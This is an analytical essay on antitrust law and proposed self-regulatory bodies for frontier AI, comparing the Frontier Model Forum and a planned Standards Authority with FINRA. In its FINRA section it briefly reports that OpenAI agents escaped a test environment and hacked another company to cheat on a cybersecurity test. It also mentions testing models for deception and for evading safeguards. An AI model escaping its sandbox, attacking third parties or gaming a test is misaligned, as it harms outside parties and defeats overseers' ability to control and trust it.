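Capabilities of concern are the hardest category to separate from competitively sensitive information. A warning that an unreleased model can break into corporate networks also reveals how advanced the model is, and perhaps when it will launch. According to Mondaq's note, discussing model capabilities and release timing carries more legal risk than warning about attacks. Forum staff could reduce the problem by removing the sender's name and the model's launch plans from warnings, but the Forum has not described such a step.

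The members' exchange about adversarial distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs, is also legally sensitive. It presumably counts as sharing threats, since the copying involves unauthorised use. But the members also have a commercial motive to stop distillation, which US officials have estimated costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit, according to Hindustan Times. Telling each other what an attack looks like is probably lawful. If they agreed to refuse service to a particular company, then like the stock exchange that cut off Silver, they would have to justify the refusal, though they would have a better reason. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Assefi, asked about this exchange in April 2026, declined to comment on it specifically but said his division monitors information-sharing in AI.

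In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used this material to develop test data and advice on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. Three months later, the Forum described "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither account gives the number of items shared or an example of a flaw that a member fixed, so outsiders cannot judge how much the sharing has achieved.

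The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members next, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to explore exchanges with governments. In May it was still working on both. Sharing with non-members would help the Forum's safety work and also its legal position, because a developer that receives the warnings without joining has much less to complain about if the Forum rejects its application.

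Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a bill to exempt some of this sharing from antitrust law. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, it would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The Forum's members already share similar information under existing law, so the bill's main benefit would be protection from private lawsuits. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill, but it is unclear whether it stayed in.

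### The cartel accusation

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier developers to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let them discuss it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, replied the next day in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accused a handful of dominant Silicon Valley companies of using fear to bend competition rules and set terms for everyone else, and called them "a cartel by any other name". He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

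Gomez drew two comparisons, both with companies that benefited from a barrier a regulator had helped to build. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating agencies for use in its rules. Gomez pointed out that it published no criteria for how another agency could qualify, and that there were still only three 25 years later. The commission had in fact recognised several more, which then merged. His other example was a 1985 European exemption for car manufacturers, which had argued that they needed to control who sold and repaired cars because cars were complex and dangerous.

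Gomez is not a neutral critic, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticised and would have to follow their rules. The *Associated Press* case also began with a complaint from a rejected competitor. In a speech two days later, Gomez said that solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

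OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He cited the airline industry as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference the same day that it was "great for our industry" to want to coordinate and take enough time to do this safely, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Neither answered Gomez's question about who gets to take part.

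Some officials shared his suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that in his personal opinion, when companies seek regulation and an exemption at once, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Former officials thought the request was unnecessary. Mondaq's note quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that real safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

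A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell or to raise what they charge. Sharing jailbreaks does neither, but a joint slowdown would limit what the companies sell, whatever its motive. A request for a waiver suggests that Amodei understood this. Investments also link some of the companies. AI Central puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, and Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have invested in Anthropic. If Microsoft and OpenAI voted the same way on an applicant, a court might not treat their votes as independent.

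### A rule that refuses open-weight developers

If the Forum barred companies that publish the weights of their frontier models from joining, and rejected Larkfield under that rule, its defence would be that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

Larkfield would have trouble proving that the rule was illegal per se, because it can develop models without the Forum, read the Forum's guidance and find jailbreaks itself. Under Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a court would apply the rule of reason, and Larkfield would have to show that its exclusion had harmed competition and not just its own business. The lack of a hearing would not be enough to show that.

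Larkfield could still argue that safety was a pretext, because the Forum admitted Meta while Meta was publishing open weights. Free models also compete with the paid ones that most members sell, and an e-mail in which a member's executive complained about losing customers to Larkfield could badly damage the Forum's case. At the third step, Larkfield could propose a less restrictive rule, such as testing and outside review before each upload, that would address the same danger and still allow open-weight developers to qualify.

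Allied Tube would become relevant if the Forum turned its rule into advice. If members with paid models voted through a paper calling open publication unsafe, and a government agency then stopped buying open-weight models because of it, Larkfield could argue that those members had acted like the steel companies in Allied Tube. The Forum would have a much better defence if independent experts had reviewed the evidence and the paper had answered open-weight developers' objections. Simply publishing an opinion is fairly safe legally, since buyers can ignore it.

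The Forum would probably win a case about membership alone, but a blanket ban would be a poor rule. An individual decision with written reasons would be easier to defend, and Larkfield would have little to sue over if the Forum still sent it the jailbreak warnings.

### A rule that delays releases

Now suppose the six members agreed that, once any of them had a model that scored above a certain level on hacking tests, none would release such a model for six months. Each would want time to improve its safeguards without losing customers by waiting alone.

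A rule that delays releases carries far more legal risk because it limits output directly. Customers would have to wait for better products, and members would no longer fear that a rival would launch first. A court could find the rule illegal per se without hearing the safety argument. Even under the rule of reason, Professional Engineers would be an obstacle, since the members' main argument would be that competition makes releases too hasty. Holland & Knight's guide contrasts an agreement to slow down, which removes competition over release timing, with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule.

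There are precedents in the car industry. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest US carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, which they had presented as a joint effort against smog. They settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be aiming to increase safety rather than limit it, but both cases show that regulators treat the pace of technical improvement as something companies must compete on.

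On September 18, 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely in public, on September 12, when three of them endorsed Amodei's call the day he made it. The plaintiffs also argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

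The subscribers' hardest task is probably to prove an agreement. Companies that independently decide to do the same thing do not break the law, and endorsing an essay is not a promise to follow a schedule. Lehane's disclosure that three of the companies had been talking for weeks may help the plaintiffs, though Asianet's account suggests that those talks were about safety cooperation, not a slowdown. Some Forum members have publicly promised to pause only if competitors do. These promises carry a similar risk, because a plaintiff could describe them as an invitation to agree.

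The best argument for letting companies agree on a delay is that acting separately may not work. When several laboratories are about to reach a dangerous ability, a careful company that stops alone loses customers and leaves the danger in place. Kanter thinks that companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, which may be true of ordinary defects but is less convincing in this case. One of the Chamber's panellists, who did not want an exemption, thought the answer was regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.

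Congress could pass a law requiring the companies to delay release, or authorise an agency to order the delay, and the companies may lobby together for either. Informal approval from the White House would not be enough. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that government officials had known and approved, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Without a statute, the Forum's members could safely share the test result that worried them, publish the reasons for caution, and leave each company to decide on its own when to release.

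## Rules with penalties: FINRA and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit corporation that writes rules for US stockbrokers and punishes firms that break them. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic used it as the model for a new AI safety body with more power than the Frontier Model Forum. FINRA's power rests on a federal statute and on supervision by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the three companies were planning to start their body without either.

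### How FINRA works

Since 1938, Congress has let brokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the main brokers' association took over the regulatory staff of the New York Stock Exchange. By 2023 it oversaw about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 individual brokers.

Under the Securities Exchange Act, a firm that trades securities with the public must belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. The main exception covers firms that trade only on an exchange to which they belong. For everyone else, a refusal ends the business before it starts, so the admission procedure is much more formal than the Forum's e-mail address:

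1. The firm files its business plan, its accounts, its procedures for supervising staff, and the records of its owners and managers.
2. FINRA's staff interview the applicant and check it against 14 written standards. These cover matters such as whether it has enough capital and whether its supervisors have enough experience.
3. The staff approve the firm, approve it with restrictions, or refuse it, and give written reasons for a refusal. If they take more than 180 days, the firm can ask FINRA's board to order a decision.
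4. A rejected firm can appeal to a FINRA council with a majority of members from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

When a firm appeals FINRA's refusal to admit it, the SEC checks whether the reasons are true and whether FINRA followed its own rules. The SEC must also overturn a refusal that burdens competition more than the purposes of the law require. If the Frontier Model Forum refused an applicant, no outside body would review the effect on competition, except a court in an antitrust suit.

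FINRA's 14 admission standards are a minimum, and a firm with ten employees can meet them. A firm that fails them may not trade, so FINRA can reject a reckless broker without leaving it to operate outside the rules. If a voluntary body rejects an AI company, the company can keep operating as before.

FINRA must file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which asks for public comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC usually decides within 45 days, but disputed cases can take up to 240. It can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

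FINRA's examiners inspect member firms, which must hand over documents and answer questions or face suspension. If a firm contests a charge, the case goes to a panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can censure, fine, suspend or expel the firm, or bar an individual from the business. The SEC may cancel or reduce a penalty on appeal but may not increase it.

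Members pay for nearly all of this through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. A small broker therefore pays a small fee, which avoids the problem an equal fee would cause for Larkfield, the imaginary open-weight developer. Small firms elect three of the board's governors, medium-sized firms elect one and large firms elect three. Public governors must outnumber industry governors, but the board itself appoints the public ones.

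### Where FINRA has failed

FINRA and its predecessor association missed two enormous frauds. Allen Stanford sold billions of dollars of bogus certificates of deposit through a member firm in Texas, and the association received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Bernard Madoff, whose scheme collapsed in December 2008, ran a member firm and had served on the association's board. A committee of FINRA's governors reviewed both cases in 2009 and concluded that examiners had missed chances to investigate.

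Part of the problem was jurisdiction. FINRA staff doubted that Stanford's certificates counted as securities, and Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA did not regulate. An AI self-regulator could leave a similar gap if it tested models only before their public release. In the most severe incident of summer 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked into another company to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent this.

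FINRA's fines are also small compared with the revenue of large firms, and the threat of losing the right to trade matters far more. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, then its largest penalty, which was roughly 4% of Robinhood's revenue that year.

Outsiders have limited ways to check FINRA's work. It publishes its disciplinary decisions, but most of what its examiners find stays confidential, and freedom-of-information law does not apply to it because it is not a government agency.

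### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the idea behind the new body on July 14, 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and have to compete for scarce engineers. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he went further, describing a board with an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

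A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks that the body would choose and keep up to date. Its developer would then be a "Frontier Lab". Developers of weaker models, such as most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. A model's classification would not depend on its country of origin or on whether its weights were open or closed.

The Forum compares a model with rivals that are at least a year old, whereas Hassabis's body would set the threshold itself. Developers would then know in advance what score would bring a model under review, which the Forum's test does not let them do. The people who set the threshold would also have a good deal of power over who falls under the rules.

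At first, a Frontier Lab would voluntarily share its model with the Standards Authority up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure the model's abilities in hacking, biology and other dangerous areas, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Where national security was involved, they would measure these abilities with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States.

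Beyond the tests, Hassabis wanted labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their own computer systems, vet key staff and fund enough safety research. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Fortune (2026) judged the idea politically astute, and companies would have to do little at first to take part. The testing period of "up to" 30 days has no minimum, so a company could hand over its model two days before launch and still be taking part. A minimum period would be more useful to testers, particularly for the slow experiments that measure how much a model helps novices with biological work.

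Making review compulsory would reverse the companies' incentives. While the label is voluntary, it brings the prestige Hassabis counted on, and a developer would want its model to score well enough to earn the label. Once a failed test can block a launch, a developer would prefer a score just below the threshold. Hassabis wanted the body to build secret tests so that companies could not train their models on the questions. These would prevent inflated scores, but they would not catch a company that submits a weakened version and improves it after the review, so the body would need to test the model again once it was on the market.

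Under the proposal, the body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. If a federal agency reviewed every change as the SEC reviews FINRA's rules, a disputed test could be out of date before the agency approved it. As a compromise, the agency could approve the procedure for choosing tests and hear complaints about individual tests afterwards.

### Amodei's aviation model

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stronger body, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis would leave that decision to an industry-funded body that earned its compulsory powers gradually. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries and use access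 to models and markets to make them comply.

An aircraft maker cannot sell a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it, and the agency can ground a type that is already flying. Such an agency has clear legal authority and does not need to persuade anyone to join, and a company that objects can take it to court. But it is slow and depends on the expertise of the companies it regulates. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public agency is therefore still open to industry influence, but the official in charge must answer to Congress.

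The two proposals differ more in what happens during the first year or two than in their tests. A reckless developer could refuse a review under Hassabis's plan until the rules became binding, but not under Amodei's, which would first need Congress to pass a law. Axios reported that the Trump administration had publicly resisted any equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI, so Amodei's plan would probably have taken longer to start.

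### From a stalled order to a private plan

At first the government seemed interested in a FINRA for AI. In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Scripps News. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled. Stan blames a lack of support inside the administration, and 李 blames opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both are probably right. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set* reports that officials told AI executives that agreement was hard to reach, while chief executives kept calling the president to object.

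The government had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, and they went ahead without it. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

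The fullest account of the plan available outside that report is 李's. The Authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a company deploys a model;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- creating a system of qualifications for independent auditors.

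The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, already does some of this work, but part of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add more tests. It was unclear how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

Setting auditor qualifications may be the Authority's most urgent task. The six companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire their auditors by the end of December, perhaps before the Authority exists. It might later have to tell one of its founders that the auditor the company hired does not qualify.

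The group was also discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to 李, the group had not yet approached some of the candidates. It is unclear which ones were still under consideration.

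The political advisers come from both parties, which would help the Authority survive a change of government. The scientific advisers raise harder questions about independence. Barnes would be advising a body that certifies evaluators, of which METR is one. Christiano sits on the foundation's board, which ties him to a founding company. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have similar ties, so a strict ban would leave very few candidates. A rule barring advisers from decisions about organisations they are connected to would be more practical.

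The group had not settled the rules for membership. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The first round would probably not cover Meta and many open-weight developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold.

By early December 2026 none of the three companies was known to have announced a launch, and there was no public charter, budget or board.

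### The Forum, the Authority and FINRA compared

The table includes Hassabis's proposal because the planned Authority grew out of it. The Forum's entries are based on its published rules, and the annual fee is estimated from its accounts.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nobody | Nobody at first; later, frontier models would need to pass review for US deployment | Undecided | Nearly every firm that trades securities with the US public |
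| Who decides | The operating board oversees the Forum; no published rule on who admits members | The body, under federal oversight | The Authority would set the thresholds; nothing known on admission or voting | FINRA's staff and board, with SEC approval for rules |
| Who pays | Members, probably $500,000 a year each | Mostly industry | Not reported | Members, according to size and activity |
| Who sits on the board | One representative of each member firm | An independent majority, with industry, government and open-source seats | Not reported | More public than industry governors |
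| What happens to a rule-breaker | No published penalty | At first nothing; later, its model could not launch in the US | Not reported | Fine, suspension, expulsion or a ban on individuals |
| Who hears appeals | Nobody, under the published rules | Not specified | Not reported | A FINRA council, then the SEC, then a federal court |

The Authority's column is blank for most of the features that make FINRA a regulator. A standards body with no power to punish anyone could carry out all four planned tasks. If the founders add nothing to these tasks, the Authority would be closer to a better-staffed Forum than to FINRA.

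### Meta's refusal

Zuckerberg advised Trump against the regulator in a phone call during the summer, according to a Politico report cited by Scripps News. NDTV Profit, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reports that Musk and Huang spoke to Trump separately, and that all three mainly feared the regulator would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Musk's involvement is surprising because he had publicly praised Hassabis's proposal in July.

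On September 15, three days after Amodei called for a joint slowdown, Zuckerberg publicly argued that every laboratory has both the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports his reasoning that companies that neglect alignment will lose customers and that companies whose models cause harm will face "significant" liability. As an example, Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to hold back its Muse AI agent until its security was stronger, without asking anyone else to do the same.

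Zuckerberg did not object to outside scrutiny. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that he wanted a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products for users rather than to AI that improves itself, and that others could do the same.

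Zuckerberg's argument works well for faults that a customer can see, because a business will stop paying for an agent that deletes its files or ignores instructions. It works badly when the victim is someone else. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack will be satisfied if the model provides it, and the hospital that is attacked never chose the model. The OpenAI incident likewise harmed another company.

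Liability should cover that case, but it comes late. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The law can make a very large company pay, but its product may be in use for years before that happens. And no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic.

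Meta's delay of Muse is evidence that a company can slow down on its own, but it is only one case, and outsiders cannot tell what Meta gave up by waiting. The argument for a body that can impose penalties is about cases where a company would lose its place in the market by delaying and its executives are tempted to launch anyway.

The Accord that Zuckerberg drafted two weeks later fits his position closely, because each company builds its own controls and hires its own auditor. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the Accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. Hassabis had spent months explaining his plan to officials and rival companies before he published it. The Accord, which was written more quickly and is looser than Hassabis's plan, received six signatures.

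If Meta stays out of the Authority, its members would pay for tests and reports that a major competitor avoids. FINRA does not have this problem, because a broker cannot leave and keep its customers. Three companies might still accept the cost if customers or insurers valued the Authority's approval, or if they expected the standards to become law and wanted to shape them.

### Barriers to entry

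Critics fear that the Authority would protect the companies that founded it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry", according to NDTV Profit. Cohere's chief executive accused the big American laboratories of forming a cartel. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

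Compliance costs, like an equal membership fee, would take up a larger share of revenue at small firms. If reviews, incident reports and an auditor cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), Larkfield would spend 5% of its revenue on them.

FINRA's record gives this objection some support. It had about 5,000 member firms when it was formed and about 3,300 by 2023, and small brokers have long complained about the cost of its rules. The financial crisis, mergers and cheap online trading explain part of the decline, so regulation can't be the only cause.

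Hassabis replies that only frontier models would face review and that any organisation could qualify by building one. The exemption would spare most start-ups, but it would end just when a small company had become a serious competitor. Larkfield would face the full requirements in the year its model caught up. The open-source seats on the board would help if their holders came from developers like Larkfield and the board could not easily replace them. The Authority could help more by paying for the tests itself and charging members according to revenue, as FINRA does.

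Under the proposal, laboratories would work with the body to fix critical flaws that appear after release. Larkfield cannot recall a flawed model once its weights are public, and more money would not change that. A rule requiring withdrawal would therefore amount to a ban on open weights, unlike a rule requiring thorough testing before upload.

Leaving open-weight developers out of the first round avoids these problems, but an Authority that covered only its three founders would miss the part of the field where mistakes are hardest to undo. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear abilities, although he expected the major laboratories' future models to be dangerous too. Starting with the founders may be a sensible way to try out the tests, but they would need to set a date for widening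 the Authority's coverage.

### A private body without a supervisor

Government supervision gives FINRA three benefits that the planned Authority would lack. The supervisor hears appeals from people whom competitors helped judge. Supervision also reduces legal risk. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to review them. Courts have likewise protected FINRA from suits for damages over how it regulates. Without a supervisor, the Authority and its members would face ordinary antitrust rules, and a company that failed a test could sue.

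The supervisor also makes severe penalties possible. A rule deters a company only if the expected loss from breaking it is larger than the gain:

$$p \times L > G$$

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* is the loss if that happens and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that launching a model a month before its review is finished would earn $400 million, and that the Authority would notice four times out of five. A fine the size of Robinhood's would give an expected loss of $56 million, and the company would launch. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million to stop it.

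A private body could impose a penalty that large by contract, for example by having each member deposit money that it would forfeit after a serious breach. A developer might accept those terms if all its rivals did. But members would have to agree to them in advance, and any member could resign shortly before its three or four most important launches. Only a law could bar a model from the US market for failing a test.

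In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the order, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private organisation may use unsupervised. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's proposal would face the same limit, so a federal agency would probably need to review a refusal before it took effect. That would be awkward for a company waiting to launch, but it is a reasonable condition for giving a private body the power to stop a launch.

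According to Stan, Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg is also among the critics. Clegg spoke for Meta when it joined the Forum in 2024. A day before The Information's report, Altman had asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. Twenty-one countries and the EU had also just called for international oversight, a call that a body run by three American companies would not satisfy.

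OpenAI defends the private body as a first step. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that industry standards would "complement — not replace" compulsory federal rules, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. OpenAI has also endorsed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. If the auditor bill passed, California could end up supervising part of the Authority's planned work.

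The history of American brokers partly supports the defence. Their first industry code rested on a New Deal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. The brokers kept a voluntary organisation going, and Congress gave such associations legal standing in 1938. But the SEC existed by then and could take over supervision at once, whereas AI has no equivalent regulator. When Trump signed the Accord, he said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). The task force he announced days later is chartered for only 120 days.

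Waiting for legislation also carried risks, because Congress was divided and models were already escaping from their test environments. Common rules for reporting such incidents would be useful even if nobody enforced them, because each company now decides for itself what to disclose. The risk of creating the Authority is that legislators treat its existence as a reason to do nothing. The founders could reduce that risk by committing in the charter to hand enforcement to a public agency once one exists.

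### Who learns about dangerous findings

If the Authority tested an unreleased model from one of its founding companies and found that it could break into bank networks, the company would need the details to fix the problem. Banks would want a warning, the government would want to run its own tests, and rival members would learn from the finding how advanced the model is. A public announcement could tell criminals what to look for.

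FINRA keeps most examination findings private and publishes its decisions when it punishes a firm. This approach would suit the Authority for ordinary breaches, such as a late incident report, but a dangerous model may require a warning before anyone has broken a rule. The choice of testers also matters. Musk proposed in September that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they would also see unreleased products. Testers who work only for the Authority, and who may not join a member company for a year or two after leaving, would be safer.

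The government's tests of hacking ability are partly classified, so a private body without government officials on it could not see them in full unless its staff obtained clearances. Hassabis planned to use the national laboratories for this work. Without government oversight, the Authority would have to leave the work to CAISI and the security agencies, or negotiate access to it.

Defenders can answer that the White House's voluntary reviews and the warnings Forum members exchange are already private. An Authority that published its test methods, a rating for each model and the number of incidents reported would reveal more than either, even if it withheld the details. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a similar division between public ratings and restricted findings.

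The companies have not described a duty to tell anyone outside the Authority when a member receives a bad result and launches anyway. A private body that kept silent then would share responsibility for what followed. The simplest remedy is to require the Authority to inform CAISI if the company has not fixed the fault or postponed the launch within a fixed period, such as ten days.
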